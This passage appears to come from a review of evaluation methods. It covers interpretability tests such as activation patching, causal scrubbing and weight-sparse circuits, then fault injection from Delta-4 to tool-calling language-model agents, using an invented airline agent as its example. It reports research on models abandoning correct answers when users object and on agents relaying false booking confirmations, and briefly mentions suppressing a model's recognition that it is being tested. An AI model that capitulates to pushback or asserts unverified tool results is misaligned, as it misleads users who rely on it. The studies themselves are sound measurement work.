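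Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small, on the task with Mary and John. They searched one MLP block for a direction that seemed to carry the order of the two names. Swapping the activations along that direction closed 46.7% of the gap between the logits of the right and wrong names. If the block carried this information, swapping all of its activations should have done at least as much, but that made the model slightly more confident in the right name. When they removed the part of the direction that can't affect the block's output, the swap closed only 13.5% of the gap. They could also find an effective direction after replacing the block's weights with random numbers. A direction in the residual stream passed the same tests, so the method does not always mislead.

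In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to calling this an illusion. They point out that the swap in the MLP block changed the model's answer at most 4.2% of the time, which they would count as finding nothing. They also take the third unit of the small network, which does carry the input, and apply the test that removes the ineffective portion of a direction. With an original input of 1 and a swapped input of 5, the output drops from 5 to 1.8, so a correct explanation fails the test.

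That is a good argument against relying on this test alone, but it doesn't explain why swapping the whole MLP block failed to move the model towards the wrong name. The block could contain two signals about the order of names that normally cancel out. Makelov and colleagues find this implausible, because the same reasoning would put such pairs in nearly every MLP block between two parts that exchange information. In their original paper, they had already argued that an effect of this size matters even if it rarely changes the answer on its own, because three such parts together would change it reliably.

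### Tests that an explanation can fail

Researchers have responded to these problems with stricter tests of explanations. One is causal scrubbing, which Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022. It tests whether changes that should make no difference according to an explanation do in fact make none. If the head's output depends only on the booking reference, the researcher can replace it with the head's output on any other message that has the same reference, and the model should do just as well. She makes all the replacements that the explanation allows and measures how much of the performance remains. If the head also used the passenger's name, the replacements would mix up the names and performance would fall. The test is less strict for vague explanations, which allow few replacements and so can pass easily.

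Another response is to train models that are easier to explain. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In their sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. For each of 20 simple tasks, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task with every other unit fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted text equally well. Disabling only a task's circuit severely harmed performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

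One circuit decides whether to close a Python list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages the detections over all the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a list inside a list. Two opening brackets in 10 tokens give an average of 0.2, and one gives 0.1. In a list of 40 tokens, two opening brackets give only 0.05, so if this explanation is right, the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. Gao and colleagues found that the full model did fail on longer lists, as did ordinary models of similar ability. Correctly predicting a new failure in the intact model is much better evidence for a proposed computation than a drop in performance after an ablation.

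The evidence covers small models, though. Gao and colleagues chose the three circuits they interpreted by hand because they seemed simple, and spent about a day on each. They say that sparse models are very inefficient to train and are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. Their attempts to use sparse models to explain existing ordinary models are preliminary.

Negative controls offer a cheaper check on larger models. Aamir and Bin Adil (2026), in *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing*, looked for a direction in the residual stream that distinguishes cases where a model abandons a correct answer after the user objects from cases where it holds firm. They decided in advance that a direction had to separate the two with a score of at least 0.70, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, and had to beat shuffled labels. They then removed the direction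 at every layer in three models:

| Model | Separation score | Change in abandoned correct answers (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.778 | −4.8 | −8.3 to −1.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.710 | +1.4 | −2.0 to +4.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B (negative control) | 0.632 | −2.1 | −5.9 to +2.1 |

Aamir and Bin Adil used the smallest model's direction, which had failed the 0.70 test, to check whether removing an arbitrary direction changes behaviour. They conclude that it doesn't, and that the reduction in Qwen2.5-7B reflects a specific mechanism.

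The control is too weak to support that conclusion. Its interval includes −4.8, so an effect as large as the one in the 7B model remains possible. The two estimates differ by 2.7 points, with a margin of error of about 5.3 points. The control also comes from a different model, so it can't show what removing an irrelevant direction would do to Qwen2.5-7B. A better control would remove random directions from Qwen2.5-7B itself. The Llama result is more informative because its interval excludes a reduction of 4.8 points.

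The direction in the 1.5B model beat shuffled labels, so it carried some information about whether the model would give in. A researcher who stopped there might have reported finding a mechanism, although the ablation gave no clear sign that the model uses the direction. In Qwen2.5-7B, the ablation reduced capitulation but nearly three quarters of it remained, so Aamir and Bin Adil claim only that the direction is causally involved.

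### Why an ablation effect is not a failure rate

In the airline example, disabling the head lowered the probability of the correct next token from 0.90 to 0.60. The model would still have written the same command, so the drop doesn't mean that the head prevents errors in 30% of bookings.

Even when an ablation causes errors, the error rate applies to a modified model on inputs that the researcher chose. The head's contribution to real errors depends on how often it malfunctions in ordinary use and how often a malfunction leads to a wrong reference. An ablation doesn't measure the first rate. It gives only a rough idea of the second, because a head that malfunctions in a real conversation won't output zeros. It may copy half of the reference, or a reference from an earlier message, and the rest of the network may compensate for this better or worse than it does for zeros.

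The unmodified model in the experiment may not behave as it does in ordinary use either. Aamir and Bin Adil had to generate text with different software when removing directions than when measuring ordinary behaviour. With the ablation software, Llama-3.1-8B fell into repetitive loops in 13% of its replies even when they removed nothing, compared with under 1% normally. The unmodified model abandoned 21.2% of its correct answers in the ablation experiment and 31.9% in the main behavioural test. The two tests used different selections of questions as well as different software, and neither selection represents what people ask in practice. The same caution applies when researchers intervene to make a test more realistic, for instance by suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested.

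An ablation can still help estimate a failure rate by suggesting where to look. Gao and colleagues used their circuit to predict that long nested lists would cause mistakes, and confirmed this in the unmodified model. To find out how often programmers would run into the problem, they would also need to know how often programmers write such lists.

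## Fault injection: the method and what its recovery rates mean

False booking confirmations may be so rare that the invented airline could test its agent for weeks without seeing one. Fault injection lets the engineer produce as many as needed. The result is usually a recovery rate, which is easy to misread.

### Fault, error and failure

Dependability engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is the cause, such as a defect that makes the booking tool confirm bookings it hasn't made. The fault is dormant until the agent calls the tool, and then it produces an error, which is an incorrect state inside the system. Here, the agent's record of the conversation now includes a seat that nobody reserved. A failure occurs when the service goes wrong, in this case when the agent tells the passenger that she has a seat. If the agent looks up the booking first and finds it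 missing, there was an error but no failure.

These labels depend on which system the engineer is testing. The false confirmation is already a failure for the booking tool's developers, but for the airline's engineer it is a fault that reaches the agent from outside.

### Setting up the experiment

*Fault Injection and Dependability Evaluation of Fault-Tolerant Systems* (Arlat, Costes and colleagues, 1993) describes a fault-injection test in terms of four choices. It applies the method to Delta-4, a European design for a computer network that keeps working when one of its computers fails. Each computer had a network board that was supposed to disconnect the computer if the board detected a hardware fault.

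| Choice | Delta-4 | The airline's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Faults | Signals forced to 0 or 1 on the pins of 86 chips on one network board | Timeouts, malformed replies and false success reports from the tools |
| Workload | Two types of message traffic among four computers | Passengers' requests |
| Readouts | Whether the faulty computer disconnected, and whether the others kept communicating correctly | Tool calls, messages to the passenger and the final state of the database |
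| Measures | Share of errors detected and tolerated, and the delays involved | Share of faults from which the agent recovers |

The fault model specifies which faults the engineer injects, and where, when and how often. Most of the faults injected into Delta-4 were intermittent, because Arlat and colleagues considered that kind the most likely. They ran almost 20,000 experiments of about five minutes each, or roughly ten weeks of testing.

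The engineer also needs to run the same workload without the fault. If the agent fails to rebook a passenger whether or not the search tool times out, the timeout didn't cause the problem. Since the agent's behaviour varies, the airline would need several runs with the fault and several without it.

Every run has to end, and this can bias the result in either direction. If the agent would have discovered the missing booking ten minutes after the run ended, the engineer wrongly records that it didn't recover. But an error can also go unnoticed until after the run, so that the system appears to have tolerated it. In some Delta-4 runs, the network kept working although the board had detected nothing. Arlat and colleagues couldn't always tell whether another mechanism had removed the error or it was still there. They suggest counting such cases as potential failures to get a cautious estimate.

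### Faults that never take effect

Fault coverage is the probability that a system handles a fault correctly, given that the fault has taken effect. This definition excludes faults that never take effect, because they don't test the system's ability to recover.

Say the engineer sets the booking tool to report false success in 200 runs, but in 80 of them the passenger decides not to change her flight, so the agent never calls the tool. In the other 120 runs, the agent discovers the problem 12 times. Its coverage is 12 out of 120, or 10%. If the engineer counted the 80 runs without a tool call as recoveries, the rate would be 92 out of 200, or 46%, and each additional run of that kind would raise it further.

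Arlat and colleagues attached current sensors to their injection devices to find out which faults had taken effect, and 93% had. In the final version of Delta-4, the network tolerated all but 18 of 4,019 effective faults, a coverage of 99.55% (95% interval 99.34% to 99.70%).

### Weighting faults by how often they occur

The engineer now tests 120 effective faults of each type. The agent recovers from 95% of timeouts, 90% of malformed replies and 10% of false success reports. The plain average is 65%, but this is the agent's overall coverage only if the three faults are equally common. Suppose instead that 1,000 tool calls bring 20 timeouts, 5 malformed replies and 1 false success report:

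| Fault | Number per 1,000 tool calls | Coverage | Left unhandled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout | 20 | 95% | 1.0 |
| Malformed reply | 5 | 90% | 0.5 |
| False success report | 1 | 10% | 0.9 |
| All faults | 26 | about 91% | 2.4 |

If fᵢ is the frequency of fault i and cᵢ its coverage, then

overall coverage = Σ fᵢcᵢ / Σ fᵢ

unhandled faults = Σ fᵢ(1 − cᵢ)

The agent recovers from 23.6 of the 26 faults, or about 91%, and leaves 2.4 unhandled. False success reports make up 4% of the faults but more than a third of the unhandled ones.

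Arlat and colleagues recommend drawing faults and workloads at random from those expected in operation, which makes this weighting unnecessary. But if the airline drew its 360 faults that way, only about 14 would be false success reports, too few to measure the agent's worst weakness well. The engineer can instead use stratified sampling, testing each type separately and weighting the results afterwards. Cukier, Arlat and Powell (1998), in *Frequentist and Bayesian Coverage Estimations for Stratified Fault-Injection*, study how to estimate coverage from such samples. With 120 faults of each type, the margin of error on the airline's 91% is about 3.2 percentage points, or 0.8 on the 2.4 unhandled faults.

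Those margins are reliable only if the airline knows how often each fault occurs. It can count timeouts in its logs, but a false success report looks like an ordinary success, so the logs may miss most of them. If there were 10 false reports per 1,000 calls instead of 1, overall coverage would fall to 70% and unhandled faults would rise to 10.5, even though the agent would handle each kind of fault as well as before.

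Neither 91% nor 2.4 per 1,000 is the agent's failure rate. An unhandled timeout may do no harm if the search concerned a flight the passenger didn't want. The agent can also fail when every tool works, for example by misreading a date. A conversation may involve many tool calls, and faults may arrive together. In a storm, the agent may have to deal with a second timeout while still recovering from the first, and its coverage for single faults may not apply.

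To turn coverage into a prediction about the whole system, engineers need a model of how often faults occur and what happens after each one. Arlat and colleagues built one for a network of four Delta-4 computers. They assumed that the network board accounts for 10% of each computer's faults and that the network always handles the other 90%. They also made the pessimistic assumption that the network fails whenever a fault disconnects more than one computer. Under these assumptions, they predicted that the network would run about 500 times as long as a single computer before its first failure.

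Even with 4,019 faults, the prediction was imprecise. The coverage interval runs from 99.34% to 99.70%, a small difference that more than halves the share of unhandled faults, from 0.66% to 0.30%. The predicted improvement therefore ranges from 400 to 800 times. The NRC, the US nuclear regulator, has published research on similarly using fault injection to supply coverage figures for risk assessments of digital control systems in nuclear power plants.

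### Whether the faults are realistic

A correct weighting doesn't help if the injected faults are unlike the real ones. Engineers call this the problem of representativeness. It is particularly difficult for software, where the engineer has to decide what sort of bug to imitate. In *Assessing Dependability with Software Fault Injection*, Natella, Cotroneo and Madeira (2016) survey the methods for injecting software faults and treat representativeness, efficiency and usability as the three goals that have shaped them.

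For this purpose, the bugs that matter are those that developers fail to remove before release. *Achieving Representative Faultloads in Software Fault Injection* (Natella, 2011) therefore proposes injecting bugs in the parts of a program where testing is most likely to miss them. Limiting injection to those parts also reduces the number of experiments. Developers would probably have fixed any real bug that ordinary tests catch every time, so the system's response to a similar injected bug matters little in practice.

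Real bugs also don't always cause obvious failures. In work with researchers at TU Darmstadt, Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues cite studies of operational systems in which software faults corrupted data as well as stopping programs. An engineer who injects only crashes and timeouts, the easiest faults to produce, would miss data corruption. The airline's agent would then have a coverage of 95%, and nobody would find out about the 10%.

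Measured coverage also depends on the details of each fault. The agent may easily notice a false booking confirmation with an empty reference and a flight that left yesterday. A false confirmation in real use might contain a plausible reference and the right flight. If the engineer injected only the obvious kind, the measured coverage could be far too high, even though the list of faults includes "false success report".

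### Findings that don't depend on frequencies

An engineer can show that a fault can cause a failure without knowing how common the fault is. If, after a false confirmation, the agent tells a passenger even once that she has a seat, the airline knows this can happen and can start looking for a remedy.

The Delta-4 tests revealed a failure of this kind. Some faults on one computer's network board also disconnected healthy computers, and Arlat and colleagues added this possibility to their model. The tests also helped the developers debug the communication software. With the original network board, coverage rose from 85.02% to 90.32% between two software versions.

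Fault injection can also show whether a particular safeguard works. The 99.55% was measured with newer software on a new board that checked itself more thoroughly. To separate their effects, Arlat and colleagues ran some tests with the newer software on the old board. Coverage hardly changed, so they attributed most of the improvement to the new board.

### Flipping bits inside a language model

*Not All Errors Are Equal* (Huang, Di and Li, 2026) uses fault injection to study how hardware errors spread through a language model. A high-energy particle can flip a bit in a computer chip, turning a 0 into a 1 or the reverse, without any warning to the user. The paper's program, LLMFI, imitates this by flipping one bit per run, either in a number the model has just calculated (a computation fault) or in one of the model's stored weights (a memory fault).

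They tested three models from Microsoft, DeepSeek and Google, with about 4 to 9 billion parameters, on 13 sets of tasks. LLMFI chose a random place in the model and injected the fault at one of three stages: while the model read the prompt, while it produced the first token of its answer, or while it produced a later token. They repeated this ten times for every question. The models always chose the most probable next token, so a run without a fault would give the same answer each time and any change had to come from the flipped bit.

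The table gives the average accuracy of the three models on four sets of tasks. BoolQ has yes-or-no questions, ARC has multiple-choice science questions, and HumanEval has short programming problems.

| Task | No fault | Computation fault, first token | Memory fault, first token | Computation fault, later token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 83.71% | 79.47% | 83.12% | 83.71% |
| ARC | 76.31% | 73.41% | 75.82% | 76.22% |
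| GSM8K | 61.22% | 59.97% | 59.02% | 60.47% |
| HumanEval | 42.43% | 38.48% | 37.43% | 41.99% |

The largest average loss was about 4 percentage points among multiple-choice tasks (on BoolQ) and about 5 among tasks with longer answers (on HumanEval). On BoolQ, the first token is the answer, so a later fault cannot change it. HumanEval answers are computer programs, which take many tokens to write, and a damaged weight can distort all the tokens that follow. This may be why memory faults did more harm on HumanEval.

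The effect also depends heavily on which bit flips. The models stored most numbers in a 16-bit format, where some bits set the number's scale and others set its finer digits. Flipping the highest scale bit turns 0.5 into 32,768, while flipping the lowest digit bit turns it into about 0.5005. In one test on BoolQ, flipping the highest scale bit reduced the Microsoft model's accuracy from 84.00% to 62.79%, while flipping other bits left it at 80.46% or higher. So an average over random bits combines many nearly harmless faults with a few very damaging ones.

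Faults in the last three or four layers did more damage than faults in earlier layers. Huang and colleagues attribute this to the model's tendency to correct itself, because later layers can dilute a wrong number, but few layers remain after a fault near the end.

They also tested a larger Microsoft model that uses only some of its parts, called experts, for each token. Memory faults while it read the prompt lowered its ARC score by 0.66 points, compared with 1.38 for the smaller model. Huang and colleagues attribute the smaller drop to faults landing in experts that the model wasn't using. By Arlat and colleagues' definition, these faults never took effect and don't belong in an estimate of coverage. The larger model may therefore be less likely to use a damaged weight without being any better at recovering from one.

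These losses apply only to runs with an injected fault. The change in accuracy can also understate a fault's effect, because a flipped bit may turn a wrong answer into a right one. On the multilingual tasks, some of the models scored close to chance even without a fault, so a fault could not lower their accuracy much.

Huang and colleagues then used LLMFI to test safeguards. One safeguard has the model generate the first token twice and start again if the two copies differ. It detected 82.20% of harmful computation faults and increased the time to the first token by 3.37%. It mostly missed faults that corrupted the model's stored representation of the prompt, because both copies depended on the same damaged information.

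Another safeguard stores the numbers in one vulnerable part of each layer in a coarser format. For the Microsoft model on ARC, this raised accuracy by 1.25 points, from 81.76% to 83.01%, when a computation fault occurred during the first token. But it lowered accuracy by 0.81 points, from 85.20% to 84.39%, when there was no fault. The safeguard therefore improves average accuracy on ARC only if more than 39% of answers suffer such a fault. On BoolQ the threshold is 31%. Real hardware errors are far less common than that, so the safeguard would probably reduce average accuracy in practice.

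### The same settings on a busy system

LLMFI can repeat a fault exactly, but in a system of many computers, repeating the same settings may not reproduce the same disturbance. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Cloud-OpsBench*, when they built a benchmark for agents that diagnose faults in cloud software. They argue that a fault of the same type, with the same target and parameters, can differ from run to run in its severity, duration and reach. A network delay that hardly matters on a quiet system may cause a cascade of repeated requests on a busy one. If two agents face the fault in separate runs, one may score better only because its incident was easier.

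To solve this, they produced each fault once on a real cluster of computers and recorded what the diagnostic tools returned. Every agent then investigates the same recording for each of the benchmark's 754 cases, which makes comparisons between agents fairer. But the benchmark can test only diagnosis, because an agent's actions can't change a recording.

Wang and colleagues planned 800 cases and rejected 46 because the faults didn't produce stable symptoms that an agent could diagnose. This may happen when the platform can work around a fault. For example, when they marked one computer as unavailable for new programs, the platform could start the programs on another. Leaving such cases out makes sense in a test of diagnosis. But in a test of the platform's own coverage, they would be successful recoveries, and leaving them out would make the platform look worse than it is.

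Some engineers accept the variation and inject faults into live systems that serve real users, a practice called chaos engineering. Netflix popularized it in the early 2010s with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down the company's servers at random. Engineers usually choose a measure of normal service, such as the share of requests that succeed, and predict that it will stay near its usual level during the fault. They start with a small part of the traffic and stop if the measure drops. The tools also work on test systems, and Wang and colleagues used one, ChaosBlade, to create network delays, lost data and overloaded processors.

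A live experiment tests the system under its real workload, so the engineer doesn't have to invent one. But the engineer still chooses the faults, so the experiment doesn't show how often they occur naturally. The risk to users also limits which faults an engineer can inject. The airline could delay 1% of live flight searches by a few seconds and see whether passengers still get rebooked. It couldn't responsibly send the agent false confirmations for real passengers, because some of them would go to the airport without a seat. It has to test that fault on the practice database, with requests that its staff have written or copied from old conversations.

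## Fault injection in agents that use tools

A tester who controls the channel between an agent and its tools can make any tool appear to fail without changing the tool, the model or its instructions. Several recent studies have done this, and some of their conclusions seem hard to reconcile.

### Changing what the agent receives

Faults are usually injected through a proxy, a program that appears to the agent as the tool and to the tool as the agent. Iannillo, Owotogbe and colleagues (2026), in *Tool-Calling LLM Agents Under Realistic MCP Faults*, built one for the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting agents to tools. For each tool call, the proxy reads the request and decides whether to inject a fault. It then passes on, alters, delays or withholds the real reply, or returns an error, and logs what it did. Because the proxy might affect the agent even without a fault,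 the researchers also ran every task with the proxy passing everything through unchanged.

*AgentCheck* (Mazumder and Lia, 2026) describes a program that records a clean run of an agent, including every reply from its tools. The program then runs the agent again with the recorded replies, but alters one of them. If the agent behaves differently from that point on, the altered reply is the likely cause. A third run can repeat the fault with a remedy in place to check whether the remedy works.

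Other studies intervene at different points. *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) selects faults at random for each tool call. *When Messages Go Wrong* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) intercepts messages between agents in a team. *Idempotency Is Not Recovery* (Xu, 2026) interrupts the scaffold at chosen moments, such as just after a tool has changed a record but before the scaffold has logged the change.

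| Study | Faults | System under test | Runs | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gupta | Timeouts, rate limits, incomplete or outdated replies | Two older models (Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o), two scaffolds | 1,280, some without faults | Agents solved 94% to 99% of tasks, depending on the type of fault |
| Mazumder and Lia | 12 types of tool failure, bad data and malicious content | Four models in five configurations | 600 with a fault | Agents handled 184 of 200 tool failures but only 95 of 200 cases of bad data |
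| Iannillo and colleagues | Six types, in proportions taken from bug reports | Two sizes of one model, three scaffolds | 1,350, of which 450 under the fault condition | The average score fell by 60% |
| Zhou and colleagues | Lost, late, incomplete, outdated or altered messages | Teams of agents with three models and three structures | Over 29,000, with 15,882 faults that took effect in the main analysis | 80.2% of runs with such a fault failed |
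| Xu | Ten types, including crashes, lost replies and repeated requests | A scaffold fed with recorded model responses | 7,513 on each of two operating systems | Full safeguards prevented all repeated actions in 200 crash and replay tests |

The studies measure success differently, so their results are not on a common scale. Gupta checks the final state of a database, while Iannillo and colleagues have a language model score the agent's answer. Mazumder and Lia mostly check whether the agent reacted sensibly to the fault, so an agent can pass without completing the task.

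The differences Gupta found between fault types are also small. Each type had 80 runs, and the agents succeeded in 79 with timeouts, 78 with incomplete replies, 77 with a mixture and 75 with rate limits, where a tool refuses a request because it has received too many. Rate limits caused only two more failures than the mixture did, which is weak support for Gupta's conclusion that they do the most damage.

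Gupta also compares two scaffolds. ReAct alternates reasoning with tool calls, and Reflexion adds a step in which the model criticises its own failures. ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults and Reflexion from 35 of 52. The difference is 13.5 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 17, so it could be due to chance. These counts cover only explicit errors, not replies with altered data, which were the harder kind of fault in AgentCheck.

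### Visible and silent faults

A visible fault gives the agent a sign that the tool has failed, such as a timeout or an error code. A silent fault, like the false booking confirmation in the airline example, looks like an ordinary reply, but its content is wrong.

Mazumder and Lia provide the most direct comparison between tool failures and defective data. They wrote or adapted ten scenarios for each of 12 fault types and ran five agent configurations on all of them. Four types are failures of the tool itself: timeouts, server errors, refused permission and renamed fields. Another four are silent defects in the data: outdated values, contradictory values, an answer to a different question and an empty result. The agents passed 92% of the scenarios with tool failures and 47.5% of those with defective data, and all five configurations did worse on defective data.

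In one scenario, the agent must find India's current population. The altered tool reply gives the 2011 census figure of 1.21 billion. It includes the year, which shows that the figure is old, but nothing tells the agent to check the date. Three configurations presented the 2011 figure as current. The other two found the recent figure of about 1.43 billion, and one pointed out that the census was out of date.

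The faults also differed in their remedies. On the weakest model, automatic retries raised the number of timeout scenarios passed from 3 out of 10 to all 10. With outdated data, the number went from 4 to 3, because the replies looked normal and didn't trigger a retry. Retries also raised the number for refused permissions from 3 to 10, but this probably wouldn't happen with real refusals, since a tool that has refused a request will usually refuse it again.

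These results have two weaknesses. Mazumder and Lia wrote the scenarios with defective data, and nothing ensures that these are as hard as the scenarios with tool failures. The pass criteria also differ. After a timeout, the agent can pass by reporting the error, whereas after an outdated reply it must first work out that something is wrong. The two kinds of fault really do differ in this way, but the gap therefore doesn't measure how many tasks the agents would complete.

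In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, a fault's visibility had much less effect on whether the task failed than on whether the failure gave any warning. Teams failed in 73.4% of runs after a message timed out and in 85.5% after an incomplete message. Zhou and colleagues call a failure silent if the run continues after the fault without an immediate rejection or stop. Among the failures with complete records, 76.2% of those caused by incomplete messages were silent, and none of those caused by missed deadlines were.

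(Their definition of failure is strict. In one run, the team gave the right answer, but three pieces of required evidence had disappeared from a message along the way, so the run counted as a failure.)

A visible fault gives the agent, or whoever supervises it, a chance to respond. The response can succeed only if the missing information is available elsewhere. In one set of tasks, Zhou and colleagues removed a tool's result before it reached the team of agents. The agents later received another result of the same kind in 82 of 110 runs, and 74 of those runs succeeded. All 28 runs in which they received no such result failed.

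### Near the ceiling, or down by 60%

Princeton University's project on agent reliability found that injected faults barely lowered performance. In the MCP study, faults lowered the average score from 8.08 to 3.23 out of 10, and Iannillo and colleagues conclude that scale does not provide fault tolerance.

The claim about scale doesn't contradict the Princeton finding, because a larger model has little room to do better if all models are near the ceiling. It is unclear why faults did almost no harm in one project but cut the score by more than half in the other.

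The MCP study used mostly visible faults. This counts against the explanation that the two projects' results differ because agents cope with visible faults but collapse under silent ones, and the projects used different mixtures. Iannillo and colleagues chose the MCP study's mixture by having a language model classify 57,240 discussions of problems and proposed changes from 1,774 public MCP projects. Explicit errors made up 71.2% of the resulting fault profile, wrong or malformed content 19.1%, and delays and missing replies 9.7%.

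Explicit errors must have caused much of the 60% fall in the average score. If they had done no harm, the score would have fallen by only about 29%, even if every run with another type of fault had scored zero.

The duration of the faults seems a better explanation. In the MCP profile, 91.3% of faults were permanent. A permanent fault applied to every tool and, in most runs, started with the first call. An agent given a permanent explicit error would get an error from every tool for the rest of the run, so retrying or switching tools would not help. In Gupta's tests, by contrast, fewer than one call in five had a fault, so a second attempt would usually work.

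An agent without working tools can succeed only if it already knows the answer. In the MCP study, for example, scores fell by 19% on a unit-conversion task, which a model can do from memory, and by 97% on a task that required current data about games, which even a larger model would lack.

The scoring made the damage look worse in some runs. In one, the agent said it couldn't query the map tool and offered to try another approach. It scored zero on every measure, although AgentCheck would probably pass that response. In another run, an agent converted the units from memory without calling a tool and scored 9.3 for completing the task. A company might well prefer the first agent's behaviour, at least when the answer matters and the agent can't check it.

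Persistence and scoring can therefore explain why visible faults caused so large a drop in the MCP study. They may also explain the difference from the Princeton result, depending on how long the Princeton faults lasted and how its graders treated an honest report of failure. A direct test would give the same agents the same errors, once briefly and once permanently. The MCP study can't provide that comparison, because only 9 of its 1,905 injected faults were transient or intermittent.

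Its evidence about scale is also limited. Iannillo and colleagues compared versions of one model with 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Without faults, the two had similar average scores on completed runs, 8.13 and 8.37, so the larger model had little advantage to preserve. The estimated difference between the shares of their scores that the two models kept under faults was −0.009, with a 95% interval from −0.39 to 0.37. Since the agents kept about 0.40 of their score on average, that interval includes both a large benefit and a large harm from scale.

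The structure around the model may matter more than the choice of model. In Zhou and colleagues' comparison, switching to a different model rescued between 0.2% and 4.5% of failed runs, while switching to a structure with a second path for the evidence rescued between 19.3% and 27.0%. The researchers injected faults into only one of the two paths, so the result mainly shows the value of an intact copy of the evidence. A fault that damaged the evidence before it reached either path would remove the advantage.

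### Whether the agent saw the evidence in time

An agent that repeats a false confirmation may have ignored evidence that the booking failed, or it may never have seen any. He, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SSCBench*, designed a benchmark to distinguish these cases. It adds four silent faults to the shop and airline tasks of τ-bench:

- **Return date.** The reply moves a return flight to an earlier date but still shows the correct outbound flight, so the order of the dates reveals the error.
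- **Payment source.** The reply gives the wrong type of payment method but keeps the identifier of the right one.
- **Item option.** The reply lists the wrong version of a product that the customer ordered. The product's own record can expose the error once the agent knows which version belongs to the order.
- **False success.** The tool reports that it has changed a reservation but leaves the reservation as it was. The agent can discover this by reading the reservation again.

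He and colleagues prepared 30 cases of each fault. They accepted a case only if the agent could use its normal tools to obtain contrary evidence before it needed the false information. This evidence had to come from a source at least as authoritative as the false reply, concern the same item and the same request or state, and be independent of the injected change. Together with what the agent could already know about the task, it had to be enough to contradict the false claim.

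They tested five agent configurations, each based on a different model, and used a case only if the configuration had first solved the task without a fault. Three configurations attempted each case three times and the other two once, for a total of 1,191 runs. The fault took effect in all but two runs. The main analysis uses only the first attempt at each case.

Two steps were recorded for every run. T_E is the step at which the agent has received enough evidence to contradict the false claim. T_S is the step at which it first uses the affected fact, correctly or not, in a message or an action. The evidence arrived in time if T_E comes before T_S, and late if T_E comes after. In some runs it never arrived. The agent adopted the error if it treated the false claim as true at any point in the run.

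The runs with the first two faults do show agents relying on an error despite contrary evidence, which arrived in the same reply. The agents adopted the false return date in all 149 runs and the false payment source in 89 of 150.

The false-success runs are more varied. The counts for each agent follow from the percentages that He and colleagues report:

| Agent's model | Runs | Evidence before first use | Evidence after first use | No evidence |
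|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 30 | 25 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 30 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 29 | 29 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25 | 2 | 20 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 27 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| All runs | 141 | 57 | 27 | 57 |
| Runs that adopted the error | 101 | 17 | 27 | 57 |

Agents adopted the false confirmation in 101 of 141 runs overall, or 72%. They had seen the contrary evidence first in only 17 of those 101 runs. They saw it afterwards in another 27 and never saw it in 57. The 72% is therefore not the rate at which agents accept a false confirmation despite having seen contrary evidence in the record.

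Only the 57 runs in which contrary evidence arrived in time can show how agents treat it. The agents adopted the error in 17 of those runs (30%) and in all 84 of the others. Most of the adopted errors therefore came from a failure to check before acting.

The same adoption rate can also mean different things for different agents. DeepSeek V4 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra both adopted the error in every run. DeepSeek V4 Pro never re-read the reservation, so its runs don't show how it would treat the evidence. GPT-5.6 Terra usually read the reservation, but only after it had used the false confirmation. GPT-5.6 Luna had the evidence first in all 29 of its runs and adopted the error once.

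Those differences don't prove that seeing the evidence early prevents the error, because the agents chose whether and when to look. An agent that checks its work may be more careful in other ways too. He and colleagues therefore also removed an interface cue to re-read the reservation and repeated 115 false-success runs with four of the five configurations. The number of runs in which the evidence arrived before first use fell from 54 to 0, and the number in which the agent adopted the error rose from 76 to all 115.

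This is good evidence that the cue matters, although removing it may have affected the agents in ways other than delaying the evidence. It also means that an adoption rate depends partly on how the tools appear to the agent. In 11 of 89 groups of repeated runs with the same interface, case and configuration, the runs differed in when or whether the evidence arrived.

The airline could use the same distinction to choose a remedy. In the invented example, its agent failed to recover from 108 of 120 false confirmations. If the agent never looked up the booking in most of those runs, the airline could make the scaffold look up every booking before the agent confirms it. If the agent looked, found no booking and confirmed the seat anyway, another lookup would not help much.

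The rates that He and colleagues report cover four types of fault in two simulated businesses, so they aren't estimates of how often agents in general adopt errors. But testers can use the distinction wherever they can specify what evidence would refute the false claim.

### Preventing, retracting and repairing an error

Testers often report a single recovery rate, but He and colleagues argue that it can combine three different outcomes. An agent prevents an error if it never acts on the false information. It retracts an error if it later stops treating the false information as true. It repairs an error if it also undoes its effects.

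The false-success runs show why preventing an error and abandoning it later need separate measures. Of the 27 runs in which the evidence arrived late, 26 ended with the agent no longer endorsing the false confirmation. Of the 17 in which the agent adopted the error despite earlier evidence, 14 ended with the agent still endorsing it. A tester who looked only at the agents' final position would rate the first group higher, although neither group prevented the error. The difference may partly reflect selection, because the second group consists of runs in which the evidence had already failed once to change the agent's behaviour.

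In 20 of the 32 item-option runs in which the agent adopted the error and later saw the evidence against it, the agent still endorsed the error at the end. A retraction in conversation may also come too late, for example if the airline's agent tells a passenger that she has a seat and corrects itself only after she has left for the airport.

These measurements are also hard to automate. For 120 runs, He and colleagues compared several automated methods with human labels. One method, an adapted version of AgentRx, looks for the causes of failures in an agent's log. It recognised 93% of adopted errors when the contrary evidence had arrived in time and 90% when it had arrived late, but only 9% when there was none. In that last case, the log may contain nothing that looks wrong. The method also found the exact step of the first mistake in only 51% of the runs that had one, so it cannot reliably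 show whether the evidence came before the mistake.

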